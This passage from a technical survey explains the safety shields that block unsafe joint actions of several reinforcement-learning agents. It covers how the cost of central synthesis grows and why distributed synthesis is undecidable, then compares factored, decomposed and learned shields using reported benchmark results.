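| Grid, two agents | 2 | 887 | 245 s | 67 s |
| Grid, two agents | 5 | 3,456 | 245 s | 830 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 2 | 41,544 | 3,545 s | 3,019 s |
| Warehouse, three drones | 5 | about 750,000 | 3,545 s | 9,822 s |

The two stages together took about 5 minutes in the easiest case and 3 hours 43 minutes in the hardest. Raising b from 2 to 5 made the second stage take about 12 times as long on the grid and 3 times as long in the warehouse.

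The two problems differ in their rules, layout and number of agents, so the table does not isolate the effect of a third agent. It does show that synthesis can be slow even with two agents. The game for the single-agent water tank had 602 states and took less than a second, while the grid game had 887 states and took minutes. One likely reason is the number of choices in each state. The grid specification has 16 input bits and 6 output bits, which allow 2²² (about 4 million) combinations. The warehouse specification has 36 bits, which allow about 69 billion.

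Later attempts ran into similar limits. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps. Brorholt and colleagues needed 78 minutes to compute a central shield for a platoon of three cars, even after shrinking the problem.

### Why the work grows exponentially

Consider a grid of 25 cells where each agent can stay or move in one of four directions. One agent has 25 positions and 5 actions. A second agent can be in any of the 25 cells wherever the first one is, so two agents have 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of positions. They also have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. With n agents, there are 25ⁿ combinations of positions and 5ⁿ joint actions, which makes

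25ⁿ × 5ⁿ = 125ⁿ

pairs of a state and a joint action. Each additional agent multiplies the number of pairs by 125.

| Agents | Combinations of positions | Joint actions | State-action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 625 | about 244 million |
| 10 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | about 9.8 million | about 9 × 10²⁰ |

A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need a quarter of a second to check every pair for four drones, but nearly 30,000 years for ten. These figures assume that the shield tracks only positions. If it also has to track ten battery levels for each drone, every additional drone multiplies the number of pairs by 1,250. The size of the game graph and the time needed to solve the game therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents.

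The shield has to cover all these pairs because it must be safe for any behaviour of the agents. An operator may give an unusual order, and a learning agent may try any action in any state it reaches. A planner with a fixed schedule could ignore arrangements that never occur in it, but a shield has no such schedule. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) gives the need to allow for any behaviour as the reason that design-time synthesis does not scale to many agents.

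Checking each drone separately would not be enough either, because whether one drone's move is safe depends on what the others do at the same step. If two drones are on opposite sides of an empty cell, one drone can enter it safely, but they cannot both enter at once.

The same combinatorial growth occurs across methods for generating robot controllers from specifications, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). The survey adds that central methods also place severe demands on communication.

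### Separate controllers and undecidability

A designer could try to generate a separate controller for each drone, such that together they always obey the specification, instead of correcting the drones from a central point. In 1990, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that this problem, called distributed synthesis, is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every specification whether suitable controllers exist. This holds even for two controllers that see different inputs and cannot exchange messages.

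The difficulty arises because each controller lacks information that the other has. *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2013) gives a version of the proof that uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. The specification requires two controllers to print the successive steps of a program's run, symbol by symbol. The environment signals each controller separately when to print and when to pause, and neither receives the other's signals. The specification compares the two outputs when they line up in certain ways. Since neither controller can detect how far the other has got, both must follow the program faithfully to pass every possible comparison. The run must also reach a halting state, so suitable controllers exist exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that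 could always decide whether they exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

*Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Schewe, shows that the problem is decidable exactly when the arrangement of controllers has no information fork. In a fork, two controllers receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other has received. Two drones with separate cameras and no radio link form a fork. If the second drone also receives everything the first one does, the fork disappears. A pipeline has no fork either, because only the first controller receives outside information and each one passes messages to the next. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, even the decidable cases have no practical general solution, because the worst-case computing time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

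Letting the drones communicate by radio does not necessarily make synthesis decidable. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two controllers that send each other everything they know in every round, over unreliable links that always deliver at least one of the two messages. Synthesis is still undecidable, because a sender may not find out whether its latest message got through. The proof uses a safety formula, so the problem remains undecidable even when limited to safety specifications. Giving every drone the same program does not remove the difficulty either. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that requiring identical controllers can make the problem undecidable even where there is no information fork.

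Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the problem is decidable for every arrangement of controllers if the specification belongs to a class that includes safety rules but excludes the operator X ("at the next step"). "No two drones are ever in the same cell" is such a rule. But a designer needs X to say that moving north changes a drone's position at the next step, or that the charging cell must stay empty for a step. With X, the problem is undecidable even for some simple safety rules when two controllers receive separate inputs and a third receives both.

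A central shield avoids undecidability because it is a single controller that receives all the information. Given enough time and memory, the designer can always compute whether such a shield exists, but the time and memory needed grow exponentially with the number of drones.

### What symbolic methods and abstraction can save

Symbolic methods describe whole sets of states by formulas instead of listing states one at a time. One drone's position among 25 cells fits into 5 bits, so the positions of ten drones fit into 50. The short formula "drones 1 and 2 are in different cells" covers about 9 × 10¹³ arrangements of the ten drones. Many tools store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no questions about the bits, with identical parts of the graph stored only once. Each round of the removal algorithm can then discard a huge set of states in one operation.

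*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) used this method on circuits with several tens of memory bits and a few hundred logic gates. Fifty bits may therefore be feasible if the formulas stay small, but that is not guaranteed. Any algorithm that solves a safety game from such a compact description takes exponential time in the worst case. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes that decision diagrams explode in size for some structures. They are still a standard remedy, and *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) recommends them for games with several other agents in the environment.

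Abstraction makes the game smaller. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of two agents on a row of six cells. To prevent collisions, their shield tracks only the signed distance between the agents, which has 11 possible values, instead of the 36 pairs of positions. This reduction becomes proportionally smaller as agents are added. With n agents, there are 6ⁿ arrangements. Two arrangements have the same distances if one is a shifted copy of the other, which leaves 6ⁿ − 5ⁿ different patterns. That is 31% of the arrangements for two agents and 84% for ten.

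Coarser abstractions save more, but they can also make a shield impossible to find. When an abstraction merges several states, the environment can act as if the system were in whichever is worst for the shield. Any shield found in the merged game is therefore safe, but there may be none even when the original game has one. The designer then has to add detail and try again. Brenguier and colleagues automated this process, but the symbolic method without abstraction performed better on the vast majority of their test problems. On some, only the version with abstraction finished. They suspect abstraction did poorly partly because their circuit descriptions no longer showed how the systems were organised.

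A designer who knows the warehouse can leave out details such as package contents, but must keep the drones' positions in some form because the rules concern collisions and shared space. Seven drones on 25 cells already have about 6 billion combinations of positions, roughly as many states as the best current methods can handle, based on the figure from Koenighofer and colleagues.

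## Separate shields for separate regions

A central shield for ten drones has to cover every arrangement of all ten, even though a drone at one end of a warehouse rarely affects one at the other. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed factored shields, each covering one region of the map and whichever agents are in it. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit the same work with bringing shields to agents that learn together, but they use "factorised" to mean one shield per agent.

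### Several learners at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. The usual model is the Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process so that the next state depends on the joint action and each agent has its own reward. To any one agent, the others are part of the environment, and their behaviour changes as they learn. A route that was safe in one episode may lead to a collision later because another agent has started using it.

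This removes the convergence guarantee that a single shielded learner can have, because that guarantee requires an environment that does not change over time. Multi-agent algorithms generally have no such guarantee even without a shield. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore prove that their shields are safe but study the effect on learning only by experiment.

The paper's central shield follows the single-agent construction, except that it treats the agents as one player who picks a joint action. It overrides as few agents as possible, and each overridden agent receives a fixed punishment. For a search-and-rescue team, the paper suggests basing the abstraction on low-resolution satellite images, which would be enough to rule out unsafe moves but not to plan the mission.

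### Joining and leaving a region

To build factored shields, the designer divides the map into regions and computes a shield for each. A shield has a fixed number of places, and each place records which cell of the region an agent is in, or that the agent is outside the region. Any agent can take any free place, so the designer can compute all the shields before deployment and does not have to recompute them when agents move.

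A border state is one from which an agent can cross into another region. An agent that proposes to cross makes two requests, one to leave its current region and one to join the next. Each step then has three phases:

1. **Assignment.** The algorithm assigns each agent to the shield for its current cell. If the agent's proposed action would cross a border, the algorithm assigns it to the shields on both sides and translates the action into "leave" for one and "join" for the other.
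2. **Checking.** Each shield checks the actions of its own agents together. It replaces unsafe actions with a default safe action, such as staying in place.
3. **Coordination.** The algorithm compares the two decisions about each agent that wants to cross. The agent crosses only if both shields approve, and otherwise it takes the default action. Any agent whose action has changed receives a punishment.

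A request to join counts as an action, so a shield can refuse it. This makes each region's game easier to win, because the shield never has to handle an arrival it did not accept.

Separate shields can have far fewer arrangements to cover than a central one. Suppose four agents share a grid of 36 cells. A central shield that tracks their positions has to cover 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, arrangements. If the designer divides the grid into four blocks of nine cells and allows two agents per block, each shield tracks two positions, each with ten possible values (the nine cells and "outside"). Each shield then covers 10² = 100 arrangements, for a total of 400. Enlarging the grid adds more shields without making each one larger.

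### Two agents in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate this with their six-cell corridor. Two agents, blue and orange, can each move left, move right or stay. They must never share a cell or swap cells. One shield, called "west" here, covers cells 1 to 3, and another, called "east", covers cells 4 to 6.

Blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4. Blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left. The east shield approves orange's request to leave, but the west shield refuses its request to join, because both agents would end up in cell 3. The two decisions conflict, so orange must stay in cell 4 until cell 3 becomes free.

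The same rules settle the other cases from this position:

| Blue in cell 3 proposes | Orange in cell 4 proposes | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Left | West refuses orange | Both stay |
| Left | Left | West can admit orange, because blue is moving to cell 2 | Both move left |
| Right | Stay | East refuses blue | Both stay |
| Right | Left | West refuses orange and east refuses blue | Both stay |

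In the last case, the agents try to swap cells across the border. The east shield might block blue from entering, so the west shield treats cell 3 as occupied and blocks orange. The east shield blocks blue for the same reason.

### Why a refused crossing endangers nobody

The safety proof covers each step separately. If no agent asks to cross a border, each shield ensures that the actions in its region are safe together, so the joint action of all agents is safe. If an agent asks to cross and both shields approve, its move is safe in both regions.

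If the new region's shield rejects the move, the agent stays where it is. This cannot harm the agents in the new region, because the agent never arrives, or those in the old region, because the old region's shield allowed for a rejection when it checked their actions. For example, if orange asks to leave cell 4, the east shield does not let another agent enter cell 4 in the same step. If the new region's shield approves the move but the old region's shield does not, the new region's shield has only kept a cell free for an agent that does not arrive.

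The proof depends on the agent being able to wait safely. A robot that moves one cell at a time can do this, but a fast-moving car cannot stop within one step. For a car, the designer would have to include speed in the regional games and choose a different default action, such as braking, with enough free space to complete it.

The specification also has to split into separate rules for each region. "No two agents are in the same cell" splits easily, because each cell belongs to one region. But a rule that only one drone in the warehouse may charge at a time does not split if several regions have charging stations. Each region's shield could allow one drone to charge, so several drones could charge at once.

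### Two agents on four grid maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield with two agents on each of four benchmark maps (ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY). Each agent had to travel from its starting cell to its target. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the target, −1 for a valid move, −10 for hitting a wall and −30 for hitting the other agent. Each factored shield covered a block of 3 × 3 cells.

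Most of the agents used CQ-learning, a form of Q-learning in which an agent takes the others into account only where it has detected conflicts. For comparison, some used independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others. Each method had ten runs, each with 1,000 training episodes followed by ten evaluation episodes. The table gives the averages as steps / reward / collisions.

| Map (fewest possible steps) | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
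|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | 30.35 / −10.20 / 20.3 | 8.66 / 89.53 / 0.4 | 7.03 / 93.85 / 0 | 7.31 / 93.74 / 0 |
| Pentagon (10) | 46.58 / −19.17 / 11.6 | 10.96 / 88.96 / 0.2 | 12.08 / 88.44 / 0 | 13.20 / 84.88 / 0 |
| MIT (18) | 20.84 / 77.33 / 0 | 42.93 / 30.38 / 0.9 | 28.38 / 73.94 / 0 | 29.96 / 37.96 / 0 |
| SUNY (10) | 34.80 / −160.18 / 72.6 | 13.97 / 84.78 / 0.3 | 11.97 / 88.44 / 0 | 14.02 / 83.77 / 0 |

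The collision figures are probably totals for the ten evaluation episodes of a run. If 72.6 collisions occurred in a single episode, the penalties, at 30 points each, would total over 2,000 points, far too many to be consistent with the average reward on SUNY.

Agents had no collisions with either kind of shield. On every map except Pentagon, CQ-learning earned more reward and needed fewer steps with the central shield than with no shield. Factored shields did worse than the central shield on all four maps. Agents needed 4% to 17% more steps, and on three maps their reward was lower by less than 5 points.

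The MIT map is the exception, with a reward of 37.96 under factored shields and 73.94 under the central shield. Delays at borders, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest can make factored shields less effective, explain little of this 36-point gap. The agents needed only 1.58 more steps on average, and each step lowers the reward by 1 point. About three or four more wall collisions per episode would account for the rest, as might the punishments for refused crossings if the reported reward includes them.

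Independent Q-learning had no collisions on that map and earned the highest reward, so the shields were not needed to prevent collisions there. It performed badly on the other three maps.

### Four agents in a continuous space

The second set of tests had four agents moving as particles in a continuous space. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues rounded positions to the nearest 0.1 and gave each shield a block of 5 × 5 such positions. The agents used MADDPG, a neural-network algorithm in which each agent models the others' policies during training but acts on its own afterwards. Their reward rose as they got closer to their targets and fell by 1 point for each collision.

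Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents averaged about 207 collisions in a task called "cross" and 14,419 in one called "antipodal". Agents with factored shields had none in either task. Rewards were similar in the cross task, but in the antipodal task the unshielded agents earned more while colliding about seven times in every ten episodes. The penalty for a collision was only 1 point, so a larger one might have prevented some of these collisions.

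Computing the factored shields took less than two minutes in every test. Central shields had failed with more than two agents on the grid maps, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues considered a central shield infeasible for the four particles. These results are clear evidence that dividing the environment into regions helps, although four agents is a small team. Their claim that many factored shields together could monitor a large number of agents follows from how the shields are constructed, but they did not test it.

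### Training with penalties alone

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also tried to prevent collisions without a shield by raising the collision penalty on the four grid maps. With independent Q-learning, no penalty guaranteed a collision-free evaluation, and higher penalties made the agents take longer to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some penalties made the agents give up on their targets to avoid each other. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly even at a fairly low penalty, but some remained.

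These agents had only 1,000 episodes to learn, and they still picked a random action 5% of the time during evaluation, which may have caused some of the collisions. Longer training helps but does not eliminate collisions. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained independent Q-learning agents on the same four maps for 2.5 million steps, with a penalty of 30 for each collision. Without a shield, the agents no longer collided on MIT and SUNY when they started from fixed positions, but in 100 test episodes they still averaged 12.3 collisions on ISR and 4.8 on Pentagon. With random starting positions, they collided on every map.

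Penalties become less effective as the team grows. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added safety penalties to MADDPG in a task where agents have to spread out over several targets. The average number of collisions in testing was 1.3 with four agents, 10.0 with eight and 38.2 with twelve. From four agents to twelve, collisions grew by a factor of about 29, while the number of pairs that could collide grew by a factor of 11, from 6 to 66.

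A policy can also become much less safe when its surroundings change. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained 30 driving policies in simulation, half on a roundabout and half on an intersection. Each policy was trained with collision penalties and one of three additional safety rewards. Without any filter on their actions, the policies with the best safety reward had 0.05 collisions per kilometre with other vehicles or lane boundaries on the map they had trained on, and 0.59 on the other map. For the other two rewards, the rate rose from 0.86 to 1.27 and from 0.71 to 1.61.

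### Waiting at borders

Factored shields are less permissive than a central shield because each one must keep its region safe even if a neighbouring shield refuses a move. Suppose orange is in cell 3 of the corridor, blue is right behind it in cell 2, and both want to move right. A central shield would allow both moves, since cell 4 is empty and the agents would stay the same distance apart. But orange would cross the border into the east region, and the east shield might not admit it. If blue moved and orange stayed, they would collide in cell 3, so the west shield holds blue back for a step. A factored shield would allow the same two moves in the middle of its region.

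Xiao and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of factored shields. They tested these shields with CQ-learning on grid maps with four agents, twice as many as in the original grid tests. The shields again prevented every collision during training, but the agents received less reward and took more steps to reach their targets than with shields that merge and split as the agents move.

The designer can reduce the waiting by drawing larger regions. Eight of the nine cells in a 3 × 3 block lie on the edge, compared with 36 of the 100 cells in a 10 × 10 block, so agents in the larger block spend less time near borders. But a shield with two places then covers 101² = 10,201 arrangements instead of 10² = 100, and the difference grows quickly with more places.

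### Hand-drawn regions and crowds

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew their regions by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods to future work. Borders are easier to choose in a building with separate rooms than in an open hall. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also relies on knowledge of the problem to divide it into regions, but for a single robot that cannot fully observe its state. In one example, the model for a room covers nine cells inside the room and four outside that the robot can reach in one action.

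A designer also has to compute shields for the whole map in advance. Xiao and colleagues therefore could not use factored shields in their particle tasks, where the space was unbounded. The original particle tests avoided this problem by using a bounded, rounded version of the space.

Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields do not significantly improve scalability unless very few agents ever interact. If all ten robots in a warehouse may gather around one loading area, the shield for that region needs ten places, one for each robot, and its size grows exponentially with that number, just as a central shield's does. The designer can keep the shield small by allowing only two robots in the region at a time, but then the other eight have to queue outside even when there is plenty of room.

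The objection is strongest for tasks that bring agents together, such as loading or driving in a convoy. It matters less in a large warehouse where robots are usually far apart and a limit of two or three per region would rarely make a robot wait. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) describes the demonstrated gain as an increase from two agents to four.

Factored shields also need fast communication. At every step, each shield must receive the position and proposed action of every agent in its region, and neighbouring shields must compare their decisions before an agent can cross between regions. Melcer and colleagues object that this assumes instantaneous communication with a central coordinator, which is unrealistic in many environments. Dividing the map means the shields take much less computation to produce, but agents must still wait for the coordinator's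 response before acting.

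## Splitting a central shield into one for each agent

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues showed how to shield several agents without a coordinator. Before deployment, their algorithm splits a finished central shield into one local shield per agent. The agents then run without exchanging messages.

A central shield needs communication for two reasons. Whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others choose at the same step. The shield's internal state, such as how long a valve has been open, can also depend on the others' earlier actions. If each agent controls one valve and sees only the water flowing through the others, it cannot tell whether a valve with no flow is open or closed, because an open valve sometimes lets no water through.

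Therefore, every combination of actions that the local shields allow must be safe, and each shield must be able to work out its next state from the next observation alone. Melcer and colleagues call shields with these two properties Cartesian and unambiguous. The first name comes from the Cartesian product, the set of all combinations that take one element from each of several sets.

### How the algorithm builds the sets

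The algorithm starts from a central shield because computing local shields directly is closely related to distributed synthesis, which is undecidable in general. If no central shield exists, no local shields exist either, because local shields that work together would form a central one.

For a given shield state and observation, let C be the set of joint actions that the central shield allows, and let Dᵢ be the set of actions that agent i may choose from. The algorithm builds these sets as follows:

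1. Pick any joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) in C and set Dᵢ = {aᵢ} for every agent.
2. Take an agent i and an action b outside Dᵢ. List every joint action in which agent i takes b and each other agent takes an action from its own set.
3. Add b to Dᵢ if all the listed joint actions are in C and the next observation would still reveal the shield's next state. Otherwise, reject b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all remaining actions and agents.

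Step 1 alone would give safe shields, but each agent would have only one action and nothing to learn. The algorithm never has to reconsider a rejected action, because the other agents' sets only grow and the combination that ruled the action out remains possible.

For example, suppose blue is in cell 2 of the six-cell corridor, orange is in cell 4, and cell 3 is empty. Only one of the nine joint actions is unsafe, the one in which both enter cell 3. The algorithm might start with both agents staying and then consider blue's actions first:

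| Candidate | New joint actions (blue, orange) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue left | (left, stay) | Add |
| Blue right | (right, stay) | Add |
| Orange left | (stay, left), (left, left), (right, left) | Reject, because (right, left) is a collision |
| Orange right | (stay, right), (left, right), (right, right) | Add |

Blue can now do anything, while orange can only stay or move right. The local shields allow six of the eight safe joint actions. Melcer and colleagues compare blue's greater freedom to a right of way, which blue has here because the algorithm processed it first. Shuffling the order of the agents can keep one agent from having the right of way everywhere.

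The algorithm then builds a small state machine for each agent. Each machine reads observations, updates the shield state and outputs the set of actions its agent may take. Melcer and colleagues proved that these machines enforce the central shield's rule and always leave every agent at least one action. The proof assumes that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the local shields allow exactly the same joint actions.

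### The joint actions that independence rules out

The smallest example of a loss has two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1,1) is unsafe. Choosing 1 could mean entering a shared cell, and choosing 0 could mean waiting. A central shield allows (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Independent sets offer these choices:

| Agent 1's set | Agent 2's set | Joint actions allowed | Safe joint actions lost |
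|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | {0} | (0,0), (1,0) | (0,1) |
| {0} | {0, 1} | (0,0), (0,1) | (1,0) |
| {0} | {0} | (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1) |
| {1} | {0} | (1,0) | (0,0), (0,1) |
| {0} | {1} | (0,1) | (0,0), (1,0) |

All other choices allow (1,1). The algorithm always ends with one of the first two rows. No algorithm could keep all three safe joint actions, because allowing both (1,0) and (0,1) requires each agent's set to contain 1, and both agents may then choose 1 if neither knows the other's choice. The shields can favour agent 1 in some states and agent 2 in others, but each time they exclude one safe joint action. If that action has the highest reward, the team cannot learn the best safe behaviour.

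A stricter rule, which loses even more joint actions, is to allow an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Action 1 fails this test for both agents, which leaves only (0,0). Adalat and colleagues find that no such shield exists in three of their six benchmark tasks. They recover lost joint actions by having agents rely on each other's commitments.

The loss can grow with the number of agents. Suppose ten drones surround a free cell that only one may enter. Eleven joint actions are safe, since either nobody enters or one of the ten does. Independent sets can allow only two of them, because only one drone can have permission to enter. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With ten agents that each decide whether to pick it, 512 joint actions are safe, but independent sets can allow only one, because any agent with a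 free choice could make the number odd.

### Rewards with central and local shields

Melcer and colleagues tested their method with two agents, first on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. One central shield covered all four maps because it tracked the agents' relative positions and ignored the walls. It allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions per shield state, and the local shields allowed 22.07, about 5% fewer. The local shields are more restrictive mainly when the agents are close together, so this average understates how many more actions they block in crowded places.

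The shielded agents trained in the same way as the unshielded ones, with ten runs per setting. The rewards were the same as those ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used, except that agents earned the 100 points only when both had reached their targets. The table gives the average reward in evaluation, with standard errors. The agents in the last column trained with the central shield and then switched to the local ones.

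| Map and starting positions | Central shield | Local shields | Central in training, local in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 89.5 ± 0.4 |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.0 ± 0.8 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 87.8 ± 0.4 |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 83.3 ± 1.3 |
| ISR, random | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 78.1 ± 1.8 |
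| MIT, random | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 82.2 ± 0.3 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 87.8 ± 0.7 |
| SUNY, random | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.5 ± 0.4 |

No shielded agents collided. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently leads to higher reward, which is fair for most settings. But with random starting positions, agents with local shields earned 8 points less than agents with a central shield on Pentagon and 5 points less on SUNY, and both gaps are more than twice their standard error.

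The last column suggests that these gaps come mostly from training. Agents that trained with the central shield earned almost as much after switching to local shields, even though the local shields ruled out some safe joint actions. A team that can communicate in a simulator but not in the field could train this way.

The shields had to stay on after training. In 100 test episodes without shields on ISR with fixed starting positions, agents trained with the central shield had 50.6 collisions, agents trained with local shields had 25.8, and agents trained without a shield had 12.3.

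In the second test, two particles moved on an open grid and had to avoid colliding while staying within 10 units of each other in each direction. Because the particles had momentum, the shields had to make them brake early. The shields observed only relative positions and inferred speeds from how these changed. When the agents observed both positions and speeds, they earned the same average reward with either kind of shield. When they observed only positions, they earned more with local shields, averaging 82.8 against 70.9 from fixed starting positions and 80.5 against 70.8 from random ones.

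One possible reason is that a central shield makes learning harder when it blocks an action at one moment and allows it at another because of something the agent cannot observe. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) suggest this explanation in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. But when they repeated the test with discounted rewards and no random actions in evaluation, the two kinds of shield performed about equally.

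### The cost that remains

For the grid maps, splitting the central shield took less than 30 seconds, while computing it took about five minutes. The time for splitting grows linearly with the size of the central shield, but that size usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even with two agents, the central shield had 71,130 states for the grid maps and 170,348 for the particles before duplicate and unreachable states were removed. The method therefore removes the need for communication, but using it for ten warehouse robots would still require computing a central shield for all ten before splitting it.

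The local shields also inherit any mistakes in the central one. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their abstractions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. Tripakis and Amato (2024) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* that the guarantee holds only if all agents follow their shields. In the corridor, blue's shield lets it enter cell 3 because orange's shield keeps orange out. If orange's shield failed, blue's would not prevent a collision.

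### When agents see different parts of the state

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. The 2024 extension drops this requirement, so an agent may be unable to tell several states apart. Its shield can then allow only actions that are in its set for all of those states, and sometimes no such action exists.

Suppose two agents must choose the same number, 0 or 1, in state A and different numbers in state B. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the algorithm fixes agent 1's choice at 0 in both states, agent 2 has to choose 0 in A and 1 in B, which it cannot do. If the algorithm fixes agent 2's choice at 0, agent 1 can choose 0 in A and 1 in B. Both solutions work when each state is considered separately, so the algorithm has to choose the agents' sets of allowed actions for all states together.

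Melcer and colleagues first list every maximal choice of sets for each state, meaning every safe choice that would become unsafe if any action were added. In the example where only (1,1) is unsafe, these are the first two rows of the table above. If each of 100 states had two such choices, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one.

They therefore turn the choice into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Some variables record which choice of sets each state uses, and others record which actions each agent may take after each observation. The formula requires that:

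- every state uses one of its maximal choices;
- if that choice forbids an action to an agent, the agent may not take the action after any observation it could receive in that state;
- every agent has at least one allowed action after each observation.

A standard solver then finds a suitable assignment or proves that none exists. If none exists, giving the shields some memory may help, because two states that look the same now may have looked different a step earlier. For example, a particle's speed can be calculated from two successive positions but not from one. The algorithm limits memory to a fixed number of earlier observations. It always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure even though a shield exists. This is unavoidable because the general problem is undecidable.

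In one test, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid had to move at every step and could see only adjacent squares. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent up to 5 units away for one step and then had to recharge. The 2022 method cannot produce shields for this task. The table gives average discounted rewards over ten runs with random starting positions.

| Recharge time (steps) | Local, no memory | Local, 1 earlier observation | Local, 2 earlier observations | Central shield | No shield (violations per 100 episodes) |
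|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The shielded agents had no violations, but the local shields reduced reward much more here than on the earlier grid maps. Memory recovered part of the lost reward, especially when the flashlight took a long time to recharge, but it also made the shields harder to compute. Splitting the central shield took less than 0.1 seconds without memory, 3 seconds with one earlier observation and 273 seconds with two, as the number of variables rose from about 15,000 to almost 26 million.

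On a 10 × 10 grid, adding one earlier observation raised the average reward from −52.4 to 57.2 when recharging took two steps. When recharging took four steps, the average reward was still −55.1, compared with 38.9 for the central shield.

### Learning local shields without a model

All these methods need a model and a safety specification. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) instead trains neural networks to act as local shields, using only feedback about which joint actions were unsafe. For each agent i, a network gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. Dividing an agent's scores by its highest score ensures that at least one action always passes.

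During training, the method combines the scores into a prediction of whether joint action a is safe in state s:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) ).

D is another network, which the agents do not use when they act. Training pushes F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0 for unsafe ones. F can be close to 0 only if at least one agent's score is also close to 0. So if the networks learn F correctly, then for every unsafe joint action, at least one agent's shield blocks that agent's part of it.

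D accounts for the safe joint actions that independent shields rule out. Suppose that only (1,1) is unsafe and the shields let only agent 1 take action 1. Agent 2's score for action 1 must then be close to 0, which makes the smallest score for (0,1) close to 0 even though (0,1) is safe. D can supply the correct prediction for (0,1), so training does not have to raise agent 2's score.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on a grid map and in two kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*. Agents with learned shields took fewer unsafe actions during training, eventually reaching zero per episode. On the grid map, they also earned more reward than unshielded agents, which at first learned to collide because a collision ended the episode and its step penalties. In the kitchens, they earned nearly as much as unshielded agents.

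This is weaker than a proof of safety, because the networks have to see violations to learn from them and may still make mistakes afterwards. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has a safe joint action. The second assumption rules out many tasks with momentum, where a car, for example, may already be moving too fast to stop.

### Local shields from a written description

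In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), the designer specifies which joint moves are safe by listing sets of states that the system may enter next. The description can include branches and repetition. For example, "enter any safe state, then repeat" describes a shield that works forever, while a list of three sets describes a three-step plan.

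A program turns this description into a global machine that gives each agent a set of actions, chosen so that any combination of actions from these sets is safe. It then builds a local machine for each agent, which tracks all the states the global machine could be in, given what the agent has observed. The local machine allows an action only if it is in the agent's set for all of those states.

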